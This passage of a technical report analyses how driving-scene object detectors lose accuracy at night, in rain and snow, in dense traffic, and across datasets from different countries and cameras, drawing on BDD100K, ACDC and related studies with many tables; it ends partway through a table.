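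Yu and colleagues report one number per cell and no repeated runs. Suppose a score varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so a gain of 1.7 could easily be chance, while a remainder of 5.3 could not. Nobody has published the actual standard deviation for this experiment. For the wheat detector, also a Faster R-CNN, *WILDS* reports standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points over at least three runs, but on a different score and very different images. The standard deviation on BDD100K may well be smaller.

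### The same design with newer detectors

Cherukuri and colleagues repeated the day and night test in 2025 with four other detectors. They simulated federated learning, in which each car trains on its own images and shares only the updated network. They scored the detectors with mAP50. Their night images exclude dawn and dusk.

| Detector | Day→day | Day→night | Night→night | Night→day | Gap | Recovered by night training | Remaining |
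|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 46.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 (20%) | 6.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.5 | 51.3 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 11.2 | 2.9 (26%) | 8.3 |
| YOLOv11 | 61.7 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 47.1 | 11.9 | 3.3 (28%) | 8.6 |
| Deformable DETR | 63.9 | 42.4 | 49.8 | 41.9 | 21.5 | 7.4 (35%) | 14.1 |

Training on night images closes between a fifth and a third of the gap, similar to the quarter in the older experiment. But the night-trained models do worse by day than by night here, whereas Yu and colleagues' non-daytime model did about equally well on both. About 15% of that model's training images were from dawn or dusk, which may have helped it on daytime images.

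The exact shares are not very reliable. Cherukuri and colleagues give two different values for some of the same results. The YOLOv8 model trained and tested at night scores 54.2 in their table but 52.9 in their text, and using the lower value would cut the recovered part from 2.9 points to 1.6. They also say they lacked the time and resources for repeated runs. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since for every detector in both experiments, training on dark images helps in the dark but leaves most of the gap.

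They also compared a YOLOv8 trained on one kind of weather with one trained on all kinds, testing both on the specialist's weather. In rain the two scored 59.0 and 59.1, so specialised training did not help. In snow the specialist scored 63.6 and the generalist 57.9. This gap is surprising because only about 6,300 of the roughly 70,000 images show snow, and because the mixed model of Yu and colleagues did no worse than the specialist in the dark. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know whether snow is different.

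### Separating light from scene

Even the full design treats "night" as a single condition, although night images also show a different mix of streets. In the validation set, residential streets make up 17% of the day images from the three main scene types and only 7% of the night images, and detectors perform relatively well on residential streets. The difference in scenes should therefore lower the night score a little, apart from any effect of darkness.

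Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a general way to split a drop of this kind. Their running example is a model that predicts whether people are employed, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Applied to driving, let P stand for day, Q for night, and R_P(z) and R_Q(z) for the model's average error on day and night images of scene type z. Let S be a mix of scene types that is common in both. Then

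E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S, for example, is the average over the mix S. The middle bracket compares night with day on identical scene mixes, so it measures the effect of the light and of anything else that changes within a scene type. The outer brackets measure the effect of the change in scenes. The method can use any feature of the images in place of the scene type, but it needs overlap. With the full image as the feature it would fail here, because almost no night image looks like a day image, and there would be no common mix S on which to compare them.

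Published numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how much the mix of scenes contributes to the gap between day and night. Bernotas's YOLOv8s has an AP of 28.9 on city streets, 23.9 on highways and 32.1 on residential streets. Weighting these by the daytime mix of scenes gives 28.2, and weighting them by the nighttime mix gives 27.8, so the mix accounts for about 0.4 of the 2.4 points this detector loses from day to night. This figure is approximate because AP is not a true average over images, and a finer split by traffic or object size might change it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method for finding subgroups that a shift harms disproportionately. In driving, one such subgroup might be pedestrians on unlit streets.

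### What darkness does to an image

Most of the remaining loss at night probably comes from how little light reaches the sensor. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects N photons on average has a random error of about √N. The error is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, where the image looks grainy. The camera can brighten the image electronically, but this brightens the noise too.

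A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects more. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car crosses its view at 10 metres per second, 20 metres away, the car's image moves 1 pixel during an exposure of 1/500 of a second. During 1/30 of a second, the longest exposure possible at 30 frames per second, it moves about 17 pixels, enough to smear the outline of a bicycle and shift a tight bounding box.

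Headlights and street lamps cause the opposite problem. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes BDD100K's night images as much darker, with harsh bright lights and low dynamic range. Dynamic range is the span between the darkest and brightest tones an image can hold. When it is low, the area around a headlight turns white and the pedestrian beside it turns black, and later processing cannot recover detail the camera never recorded.

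Changing the confidence threshold recovers little of the accuracy lost at night. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* tested a small YOLO detector, trained only on COCO, on BDD100K vehicles and picked the best threshold for each condition. On clear nights this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold, by only 0.014.

Any objects that the annotators missed in the dark also distort the split. In the train-on-each design, a night-trained model loses points for detecting these objects, and the loss is counted as intrinsic difficulty even though the detections are correct.

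### What rain does to an image

In rain, falling drops scatter light, drops on the windscreen hide or distort parts of the view, wet roads reflect lamps and brake lights, and people put up umbrellas and hoods. Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, measured the net effect of these changes on BDD100K images. They used only daytime images, because a camera can keep its overall brightness steady by adjusting exposure and gain in daylight but not in the dark. Using the pixel labels of 210 rainy and 1,905 dry images, they cut out each object and the strip of background around it.

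| Change in rain | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | −20.2% | −26.4% |
| Hue value | −18% | −20% |
| Pixel variance | −12% | −14.4% |
| Mean brightness | +5% | No significant change |

Rainy images are washed out, smoother and redder. Brophy and colleagues tentatively attribute the redness to reflected brake lights. The background also loses detail, but the objects do not.

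Rain barely changed the overall detection scores. Brophy and colleagues ran seven detectors, all trained only on COCO, on about 2,900 rainy and 27,400 dry images. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 went from 39.0 on dry images to 38.0 on rainy ones for Faster R-CNN, and from 31.1 to 31.3 for a medium-sized YOLOv8. Medium-sized objects generally became slightly easier to detect in rain, while large ones became harder. RTMDet's AP on large objects, averaged over IoU thresholds, fell from 51.2 to 44.8. Brophy and colleagues guess that objects stand out more when the background loses detail, although their own measures of contrast between object and background fell slightly in rain. Large objects are close to the car and cover more of the image, so a drop on the windscreen is more likely to hide part of them.

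The measured drop in rain is small partly because of the labels. Brophy and colleagues found light rain, heavy rain and a street where the rain seemed to have stopped among the images tagged "rainy", and wrong tags shrink the measured drop. They also cite Hnewa and Radha, who hand-picked rainy images and found that mAP fell by 5% for Faster R-CNN and 2% for YOLOv3. These drops are larger, but still small compared with the drop at night.

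*Detector Operating Behavior Inference* expresses the difference between two conditions as a distance. Its measurements on vehicles supported merging daytime rain with daytime snow. Daytime rain is 0.50 from clear days, barely more than the 0.44 between two samples of the same condition. City streets and highways, both by day, are 1.14 apart, so road type matters more to this detector than daytime rain. For large vehicles alone, daytime rain (0.93) and snow (0.95) both exceed the sampling noise of 0.82, which fits the losses on large objects that Brophy and colleagues found.

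Rain has a larger effect at night than by day. The distance from clear days is 1.88 for clear nights and 2.36 for rainy nights, the largest value for any condition. Rain plausibly worsens the existing problems of night images, because a wet road reflects every lamp and drops on the windscreen spread the glare.

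## Testing for traffic density

BDD100K has tags for weather, scene and time of day, but none for traffic density. To test how well a detector works in dense traffic, a tester has to build a density tag from the box labels. An image could count as dense because it has many boxes, because its objects hide one another, because most of them are small, or because neighbouring boxes overlap, and each definition selects different images.

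### Building a density tag from the labels

The number of boxes per image is the easiest measure of traffic density to compute. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* counts people and vehicles in the validation images, and the averages below are those counts divided by the number of images. People include riders, and vehicles are cars, trucks and buses. "Small" means less than 64 pixels tall in the original image.

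| Validation images | People per image | Vehicles per image | Small people | Small vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, day | 2.9 | 12.0 | 63% | 71% |
| City street, night | 1.1 | 9.9 | 57% | 70% |
| Highway, day | 0.3 | 10.7 | 74% | 81% |
| Highway, night | 0.1 | 7.7 | 67% | 80% |
| Residential, day | 0.7 | 12.9 | 63% | 72% |
| Residential, night | 0.2 | 11.4 | 35% | 66% |

Vehicles per image vary by a factor of less than two across these groups, but people vary by a factor of about 30. A tag based on all boxes would therefore mostly count cars. It would rate a highway jam with 15 cars as denser than a crossing with four cars and eight pedestrians. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a simulated driving dataset, avoids this problem by setting the two densities separately, with 50, 100 or 250 vehicles and 100, 200 or 400 pedestrians in each virtual town.

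A good pedestrian score on the whole of BDD100K shows little about performance on crowded pavements, because most of its images contain few people. Yu and colleagues report an average of 1.2 persons per image, against 7.0 for Cityscapes. They attribute the gap to the highways and other non-city scenes in BDD100K, but this is only part of the reason, since even its daytime city streets average just 2.9 persons per image. BDD100K does include crowded scenes, and it has more than four times as many labelled persons in total as Cityscapes (86,047 against 19,654), but the tester has to select the busy images.

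Another measure is the number of boxes in an image with BDD100K's "occluded" label, which marks partly hidden objects. The number is a better measure than the share, since an image with a single half-hidden car has a share of 100%. About half the boxes in the detection set have the label. In the separate set of labelled videos for tracking, about two thirds do, ranging from 58% for persons to nearly 100% for trains. The label doesn't distinguish a pedestrian behind a lamp post from one behind a van, or one who is 10% hidden from one who is 90% hidden.

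Box size needs no extra labels, but it depends on distance as well as traffic. In daytime highway images, 81% of vehicles are small, even though there are slightly fewer vehicles per image than on city streets. Vehicle size may affect detectors more than the number of vehicles does. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* places daytime city and residential streets, which have similar shares of small vehicles, 0.42 apart on its distance scale, not far above the 0.29 between two samples of the same scene. Highways are more than 1.1 from both, but they differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

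To measure overlap, the tester computes the IoU of every pair of same-class boxes in an image and counts the pairs above a threshold, such as 0.5. This measure comes closest to what people mean by a crowd, and it predicts a type of detector error described below. The tester should first check whether the annotators drew boxes around whole objects or only their visible parts, because boxes around visible parts overlap less.

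Missing labels affect all four measures. City images have 62% fewer labeled people by night than by day, but only 17% fewer labeled vehicles. Most of the drop in people is surely real, since fewer people walk at night. But the share of people who appear small in the image also falls at night, while the share of small vehicles hardly changes. This would be expected if annotators missed some distant pedestrians in the dark but could still see cars by their lights. If so, a crowded street at night can look sparse in the labels.

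Using the detector's own output instead would be worse. If a detector misses nine of ten pedestrians, a tag based on its boxes would mark the image as sparse, and the failure wouldn't count in the "dense" results. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-scanner detection, has this problem in its "far" condition but not in its weather labels, which don't depend on the detector. It defines "far" by the distance at which the detector places a box, so a distant car that the detector misses entirely never enters the "far" group.

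### Why crowded scenes are harder

Crowded images tend to contain small objects because only a few large ones fit side by side. An image 1,280 pixels wide has room for about six cars that are each 200 pixels wide, so an image with 25 cars must show most of them at a distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high at 20 metres and 34 pixels high at 50 metres. Many detectors first shrink the image to a width of 640 pixels, which leaves the distant pedestrian 17 pixels high and about 6 wide. The finest detection grid in these detectors usually has cells of 8 by 8 pixels, so two distant pedestrians next to each other can fall into the same cell.

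*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven pedestrian detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99% and found that detection worsened as less of the pedestrian was visible. Detectors that predict boxes in a single pass were particularly prone to false alarms and low confidence. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), which covers only 150 scenes, found that occlusion affected how often every detector missed pedestrians, and that it affected camera-based detectors more than laser-based ones.

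The remaining problem comes from non-maximum suppression (NMS). Most detectors propose several boxes for the same object, and NMS deletes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, then repeats this with the most confident box that remains.

Suppose two pedestrians are crossing the road, one slightly behind the other. Their bounding boxes are both 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the second is 10 pixels to the right of the first. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the combined area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The network detects both people, with confidences of 0.92 and 0.85, but NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first box and deletes the second. The evaluation then counts one missed pedestrian, although the network had found both.

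A threshold of 0.7 would keep the second pedestrian's box, but it would also keep more duplicates. If the network draws an extra box around a lone pedestrian, shifted 10 pixels from the correct one, the two boxes also have an IoU of 0.6. No threshold can remove that duplicate and keep the second pedestrian's box, because the rule depends only on the IoU.

For two boxes of the same size, shifted sideways by a fraction d of their width,

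IoU = (1 − d) / (1 + d)

so NMS with threshold t deletes one of them whenever d < (1 − t) / (1 + t). At t = 0.5, this happens when the shift is less than a third of the width, or about 20 centimetres for pedestrians 60 centimetres wide who are equally far from the camera. At t = 0.7 it is about 11 centimetres. Such overlaps are rare on a quiet street and common at a busy crossing. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) notes that its crowded images complicate NMS in a way that KITTI's do not, since KITTI has only about one pedestrian per frame.

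Before running any detector, a tester can estimate how many real objects non-maximum suppression (NMS) will wrongly remove by applying it to the labelled boxes with arbitrary confidence scores. If NMS deletes 40 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, a detector that uses the same threshold can find at most about 96% of them.

Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv8 depend on NMS, but some detectors don't need it. Training for DETR and its descendants pairs each labelled object with exactly one predicted box and penalises any extra box on the same object, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. These descendants include the Deformable DETR that Cherukuri and colleagues tested and the RT-DETR that Bernotas tested. YOLOv10 also aims to work without NMS, though *Detector Operating Behavior Inference*, which uses it, still lists an NMS threshold of 0.7 among its settings. A detector without NMS can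 still merge two people into one box if the pixels show only one blurred shape. Neither Bernotas nor Cherukuri and colleagues split their scores by density, so their results don't show whether dropping NMS helps in crowds.

### Object count and robustness in *Robust Onion*

The most direct measurement of how object count affects robustness comes from tests of open-vocabulary detectors, which take an image and a text list such as "person, car, traffic light" and draw boxes around whatever matches. Because these detectors have no fixed list of classes, a tester can run one on BDD100K without training it there. *Robust Onion* compares six families of them on COCO photographs and on artificially degraded copies. It measures robustness as the score on degraded images divided by the score on clean ones.

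The main degradation is pixelation. At severity 3, the software shrinks the image to an eighth of its width and height and enlarges it again, so an object 32 pixels wide keeps only about 4 pixels of detail. A version of GLIP, one of the six families, fell from an mAP of 46.6 to 26.2, a robustness of 0.56. A version of YOLO-World fell from 45.4 to 10.1, a robustness of 0.22. Detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness, regardless of the rest of the network, and adding words such as "low-resolution" to the text made little difference.

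The researchers then grouped the COCO images by their number of labelled objects. Detectors were very robust on images with one or two objects. Robustness began to fall above about three objects and levelled off around ten. Beyond 25, it fluctuated, probably because few images have that many objects. Detectors handled pixelation much better on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than on those smaller than 32 by 32. Overlap between boxes had almost no effect, which surprised the researchers.

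The finding that overlap adds little to the harm from pixelation doesn't contradict the tests of partial occlusion. Robustness tests compare a detector's results on the same image before and after degradation. If a pedestrian is so well hidden that the detector misses them even in the clean photograph, pixelation can't make the result worse, so the miss doesn't count against robustness. Detectors may still find overlapping objects less easily than separate ones.

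This experiment also doesn't separate object count from object size. Images with many objects mostly have small ones, and pixelation destroys small objects first, so the fall between three and ten objects may be largely an effect of size. Comparing images with few and many objects of similar size would separate the two effects, but *Robust Onion* breaks down its results by count or by size, not by both at once. In another test, a detector drew one large box around the whole group in degraded images with many objects. This error does depend on the number of objects, and the researchers didn't find it in images with three or four, even when these overlapped heavily.

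In the six groups of BDD100K images in the table above, the average image has 10.8 vehicles, not counting people, signs and traffic lights. Most driving images would probably lie near or beyond the point where the COCO curve levels off, so copying its thresholds would put a large part of BDD100K into a single "dense" group. It is better to divide the driving images into thirds by number of vehicles, and separately by number of people. Pixelation also resembles the effects of distance or heavy image compression more than those of darkness or rain.

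*Robust Onion* also tests a small version of GLIP on real BDD100K images, without splitting them by object count. The scores are mAP50.

| Version of GLIP | Partly cloudy | Overcast | Rainy | Snowy | Foggy | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on BDD100K | 43.4 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 31.4 |
| Small add-on trained on BDD100K | 66.8 | 73.1 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 55.2 |
| Whole network trained on BDD100K | 71.3 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 66.4 |

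Weather makes little difference in these results. The untrained version scores 1.7 points lower in rain than in partly cloudy weather, while training the whole network on BDD100K adds about 29 points in both conditions. The foggy scores come from only about 13 images. Training the whole network also left it unfit for other uses, as its COCO score fell from 46.6 to 3.0. The add-on has 1/96 as many trainable parameters, and the model with the add-on still scored 33.4 on COCO.

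Oddly, the last column's score on all images is lower than the score in every kind of weather shown. The table has no column for clear weather or time of day, so the missing images must pull the total down. Most of them are clear images, which include a larger share of night scenes than the rainy ones. But the rainy images also include many night scenes and still score 41.7, so darkness alone is unlikely to explain a total of 31.4. The subsets may have been scored differently from the whole, for example with a different set of classes in the mean. Without separate night scores, the cause can't be determined from this table.

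The COCO experiment is also less closely linked to real weather than it looks. The researchers chose their artificial degradations to shift the network's internal features in the same way as BDD100K's weather does. They found that overcast images shift the features strongly and that rain and snow shift them little. Yet overcast images get the highest score in the table, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much a condition hurts detection.

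### When density looks like weather

Weather and darkness change how many people are on the street. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, images from Leipzig average 1.8 pedestrians, the fewest of any city, probably because it was raining during the recording. Images from Lyon average 9.5. A detector may do better on the Leipzig images only because the streets are emptier.

Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians in sparse scenes and 60% in dense ones, whatever the weather. On dry days, half of all pedestrians are in dense scenes, so its overall recall is 70%. In the rain, only a tenth are, so its overall recall is 78%, and rain seems to help. Even if rain lowered recall by 5 points in both kinds of scene, overall recall in the rain would be 73%, still higher than on dry days.

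Precision can push the other way. If there are n people per image, and the detector finds a share r of them and raises f false alarms per image, then

precision = rn / (rn + f)

A detector that finds 70% of people and raises 0.5 false alarms per image has a precision of 80% on BDD100K's city streets by day, which average 2.9 people per image, but 61% at night, when the average is 1.1. Its average precision (AP) for people falls at night, even though its behaviour hasn't changed, because the same number of false alarms is counted against fewer correct detections. Holding the false-alarm rate fixed is a simplification, because crowds cause some false alarms, though others come from signposts and shop windows that are there at any hour. Testers can avoid the effect of density on precision by comparing recall at a fixed number of false alarms per image.

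Other studies have the same problem. In *EviScope* (2026), a 3D detector's overall score ranges from 28 in rain to 41 in the highest-scoring weather tag. The paper warns that the rain frames come from a different mix of routes, so the scores show where the model is strong rather than what causes its errors. *Uncertainty Evaluation* excluded night recordings from its nuScenes scenes so that clear and rainy frames would not differ in lighting, but the two groups still differed in location and traffic.

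*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that follows signs through video and missed 0.49% of them in more than 2,500 hours of driving. The researchers suggest that bad weather helps the system because cars drive more slowly, which gives it more frames of each sign. They attribute its low miss rate in cities partly to slower driving too, and partly to the larger number of objects there, which makes each miss a smaller share of the total.

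Simulation can remove the correlation between weather and traffic. Sun, Segu and colleagues chose the weather, the time of day, and the vehicle and pedestrian densities independently for each simulated drive, so rainy and dry drives have the same traffic on average. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear days scored an mAP of 46.9 on clear days, 41.3 in rain and 15.4 at night. Differences in traffic can't explain these drops, though simulated darkness may be harder or easier than real darkness. The dataset would also allow a direct test of whether night lowers scores more in dense traffic than in sparse traffic, but the paper gives scores only by weather and time of day.

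A tester can check whether crowding worsens the effect of darkness by comparing recall on four groups of real images: sparse day, dense day, sparse night and dense night. If recall drops from day to night by, for example, 5 points in sparse scenes and 12 in dense ones, crowding makes the effect of darkness worse. If the drop is the same in both, the two effects add. Using only city streets keeps the scene type fixed, and BDD100K's validation set has enough city images for this, with 8,817 people by day and 2,813 by night.

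The 286 rainy-night images in the validation set are too few to divide into two usable groups, but the training set has another 2,208. For a detector that never trained on BDD100K, such as an open-vocabulary detector or one trained only on COCO, these are just as suitable for testing as the validation images. For any other detector, the tester would have to set some of them aside before training and keep all images from the same recording on one side of the split.

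## Testing on data from another place and camera

BDD100K has too few images of fog and rainy nights for some tests, so testers who need more bad weather usually turn to a second dataset. That dataset also differs in its road signs, car models, camera lens, camera position and annotation rules, so a low score on it combines the effects of all these differences with the effect of the weather.

Yu and colleagues found that a large part of the drop in performance on a new dataset can be unrelated to weather. They trained the same segmentation network on Cityscapes and on BDD100K, and each version did much worse on the other dataset. The Cityscapes version could not recognise American traffic signs and mislabelled the sky. They attributed this to differences in infrastructure, which is a plausible explanation for the signs but less so for the sky, which isn't infrastructure. Differences between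 the cameras may matter more there. Their sample images don't show how much each cause contributes.

ACDC, the Swiss dataset of bad conditions, differs from BDD100K in at least six ways besides its weather.

| | BDD100K | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Switzerland |
| Camera | Drivers' phones, 1,280 × 720 pixels | GoPro Hero 5, 1,920 × 1,080 pixels |
| Mounting | Behind the windscreen | In front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, behind it in fog, rain and snow |
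| Labelling of hard images | Same procedure as for clear images | With a clear image of the same place and the video |
| Object classes with boxes | Ten | Eight (no traffic lights or signs) |
| Labelled vehicles per image in bad conditions | 10.2 | 5.1 |

All six differences enter the BDD100K-to-ACDC test in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*

### Recording the same streets twice

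The images in *ACDC* come from several days of driving around Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. Each bad-weather drive had only one difficulty. The foggy drives, for example, took place by day and without rain or snow. *ACDC* includes only the stretches where the condition was intense. This separates the conditions cleanly, but it leaves out rainy nights and drizzle.

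They then drove every route again in clear daylight. To pair the frames, a program aligned the two whole sequences of GPS positions instead of looking up the nearest clear frame for each hard one. This works better on routes that cross themselves, where the nearest frame may come from another pass through the same junction, facing a different way.

The researchers picked 4,006 images from the recordings by hand: 1,000 in fog, 1,006 at night, 1,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. They looked for varied and complex scenes, at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. They split the data by location, so no place appears in both the training and the test images, even in different weather. The training set has 1,600 hard images, the validation set 406 and the test set 2,000.

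Annotators labelled each hard image in two stages. In the first, they saw only that image and left blank every pixel they could not classify with certainty. In the second, they used the clear image of the same place and the original video to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. Pixels that were still unclear stayed blank, and the evaluation ignores them. Labelling an image took 3.3 hours on average.

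The two stages also produce a mask, which marks a pixel as invalid if its label changed between stages. A person could not label these pixels reliably from the hard image alone. The ordinary mIoU still includes them, so a network loses points for missing things that a person would also have missed.

The masks can be used to estimate how much unreadable regions matter. *ACDC* defines a score for networks that also output a confidence for each pixel. At a given threshold, a pixel with lower confidence is treated as unreadable, which raises the score if the mask also marks it unreadable and lowers the score if not. The final score is the average over many thresholds. When the researchers gave the network RefineNet the true masks as its confidence, its score rose from 52.2 to 61.1 at night, but only from 66.4 to 67.9 in rain. Unreadable regions are therefore a large part of the difficulty at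 night and a small part in rain. RefineNet's own confidence values didn't help at night, where it scored 51.4 with them.

### How models trained on Cityscapes fare

Cityscapes and ACDC use the same 19 classes for semantic segmentation, so a network trained on one can run on the other without label conversion. Each cell below gives two mIoU scores, the first for a network trained on Cityscapes and the second for the same type of network trained on all four ACDC conditions.

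| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 / 65.7 | 29.0 / 55.5 | 52.6 / 68.7 | 43.3 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 / 54.5 | 30.1 / 45.3 | 44.5 / 59.3 | 40.2 / 57.1 | 38.0 / 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 / 69.1 | 25.0 / 60.9 | 50.0 / 74.1 | 42.0 / 69.6 | 41.6 / 70.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 / 74.7 | 20.6 / 65.3 | 44.8 / 77.7 | 35.1 / 76.3 | 35.3 / 75.0 |

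Every network does worst at night and best in rain, whichever dataset it trained on, but the ranking of the networks changes completely with the training data. HRNet is the weakest of the four after training on Cityscapes and the strongest after training on ACDC. Limited capacity does not explain its low score, because a single HRNet trained on both datasets reached 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC. A tester who chose a network by its ACDC score after Cityscapes training would therefore reject the one that does best after training on ACDC.

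It is tempting to read the difference between the two numbers in a cell as the value of training in bad weather. But training on ACDC also teaches a network about Swiss streets and the GoPro camera. An extended version of *ACDC* makes it possible to separate the two, because the researchers labelled 1,503 of the clear images as well and tested on 500 of them. DeepLabv2, trained on Cityscapes, has these scores:

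- 65.1 on the Cityscapes validation images
- 51.7 on ACDC's clear test images
- 38.0 on ACDC's hard test images

Of the 27.1 points lost in total, 13.4 are lost between Germany and Switzerland in good weather, and the other 13.7 in fog, darkness, rain and snow. So about half of the loss is unrelated to the weather. A tester without the clear Swiss images would report a relative drop of 42%, while the drop from clear to hard images within ACDC is 26%.

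Training on the target data shrinks both the loss from a new place and camera and the loss from hard conditions. DeepLabv2 networks trained on ACDC's own labels score 62.5 on the clear images and 55.3 on the hard ones. The gap between clear and hard falls from 13.7 to 7.2 points, and the remaining gap is a rough measure of intrinsic difficulty. SegFormer, a newer transformer network, does better but shows the same pattern. It scores 68.4 on clear and 56.8 on hard images when trained on Cityscapes, and 72.4 and 67.8 when trained on ACDC. These comparisons are not perfectly fair, since the networks for hard images had 1,600 training images and those for clear images had 800.

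*ACDC* calls the change from Cityscapes to its clear images a sensor-level shift, arguing that the two regions are similar and only the camera differs. That seems too narrow, since Cityscapes shows only cities while ACDC includes highways and rural roads, and Swiss pavements and signs may look different from German ones. DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes reaches an IoU of 48.2 for pavements on the clear Swiss images, against 74.7 after training on such images. The camera alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the published scores don't settle it.

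The drop in score also differs by class. The Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv2 scores 30.1 on traffic lights in the clear images and 33.0 in the hard ones, so its weakness on traffic lights comes from the place or the camera. Its score for sky falls from 84.2 to 44.2, and is only 2.9 at night, while its score for persons falls 4.2 points, from 47.3 to 43.1. The drop for sky accounts for about 2 of the 13.7 points of mIoU lost, though recognizing sky matters far less for driving than recognizing pedestrians.

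Another experiment supports the view that place and camera matter. The researchers trained four copies of DeepLabv3+, each on the 400 training images of one condition, and tested all of them at night. The copy trained on night images scored 59.2. The copies trained only on daytime fog, rain or snow scored 40.7, 46.0 and 38.0, far above the 25.0 of the network trained on Cityscapes. Part of this gain probably comes from training on images from the same country and camera as the test images. Part may also come from training on low-contrast images, and separating the two effects would require a copy trained on clear Swiss images.

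Methods that adapt a network to unlabelled target images also perform differently on the two kinds of shift. *ACDC* tested ten such methods on DeepLabv2 with the hard images, and six made the network worse. On the clear images, all eight tested methods improved it, and one beat the network trained with labels. Newer methods built on SegFormer do better, and the best reaches 70.4 on the hard images, up from a starting score of 56.8.

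### What the pairs leave uncontrolled

The camera was mounted in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The fog, rain and snow images were therefore taken through glass, with its reflections, drops and dirt, which probably makes the effect of those conditions look somewhat larger than it is. This does not affect the comparison between clear and night images.

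The two images of a pair show the same street but not the same traffic. *ACDC*'s detection scores suggest how much that can matter. A Faster R-CNN detector, trained on Cityscapes, had these AP values at an IoU threshold of 0.50:

| | Person | Car | Rider | Motorcycle | Bicycle | Mean of all eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 22.1 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Hard images | 22.8 | 51.9 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 20.8 |

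Fog and darkness can hardly make cars easier to find, so the cars in the hard images are probably easier to detect for other reasons, perhaps because they are nearer or there are fewer at a time. The mean falls almost entirely because of two-wheelers and their riders. Part of that fall may only reflect emptier streets, since fewer people probably cycle in snow or after dark.

The two images of a pair don't line up exactly. In *BTSeg*, Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2023) trained a network to produce similar internal features for both images of a pair. They first warped one image onto the other and discarded the pairs unsuitable for warping. Of the 400 training pairs per condition, they kept 370 in rain, 346 at night, 319 in snow and 277 in fog. The misalignment hardly affects average scores on the same set of streets, but it rules out comparing the images directly pixel by pixel.

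Their network's improvement from training on the Swiss pairs carried over to other places. On ACDC, the network scored 70.5, against 59.3 for a SegFormer trained only on Cityscapes. On 922 hard images from other collections, including BDD100K, it scored 51.8 against 40.2. The gain was between 11 and 12 points both times, although the scores outside Switzerland were much lower.

### Cars that are too big

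A geographic difference can look like a failure of perception. A clear example comes from 3D detection, where a model draws a box around each car in space, usually from laser-scanner (lidar) points. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) converted five datasets to one format, trained two detectors on each and tested them on the others. A car counted as found if the 3D IoU, the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined volume, exceeded 0.7. On nearby, unobstructed Waymo cars, a detector trained on the American Waymo data had an average precision (AP) of 85.3 out of 100, while one trained on KITTI, from Germany, had 11.9.

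They then lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI. Below about 0.4, detectors from the other datasets did as well as the one trained on KITTI itself. They were finding the cars but drawing the boxes wrongly, and the boxes had the size of cars at home. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, give the average dimensions: 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo. If a detector places a box of average Waymo size exactly over an average KITTI car, then

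IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.6 / 18.1 = 0.53

The detection fails although its position is perfect.

Wang and colleagues put the difference down to the cars themselves, since Americans buy pickup trucks and Germans buy compact cars. They ruled out loosely drawn boxes by checking that most labelled boxes fit tightly around the laser points inside. The datasets could still have different labelling rules, for example about wing mirrors, and a 30% difference in width is large enough to raise that possibility.

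Giving each detected car its true size shows how much of the loss is due to size alone. For "resized training cars", the cars in the source data, including their laser points, were stretched or shrunk to the target's average size, and training then continued on them. This needs no labelled target images, only average dimensions, which could come from vehicle registration offices or car sales data. Another option is to continue training on ten labelled scenes from the target.

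| AP for nearby, unobstructed cars | No repair | True sizes | Resized training cars | Ten labelled scenes | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
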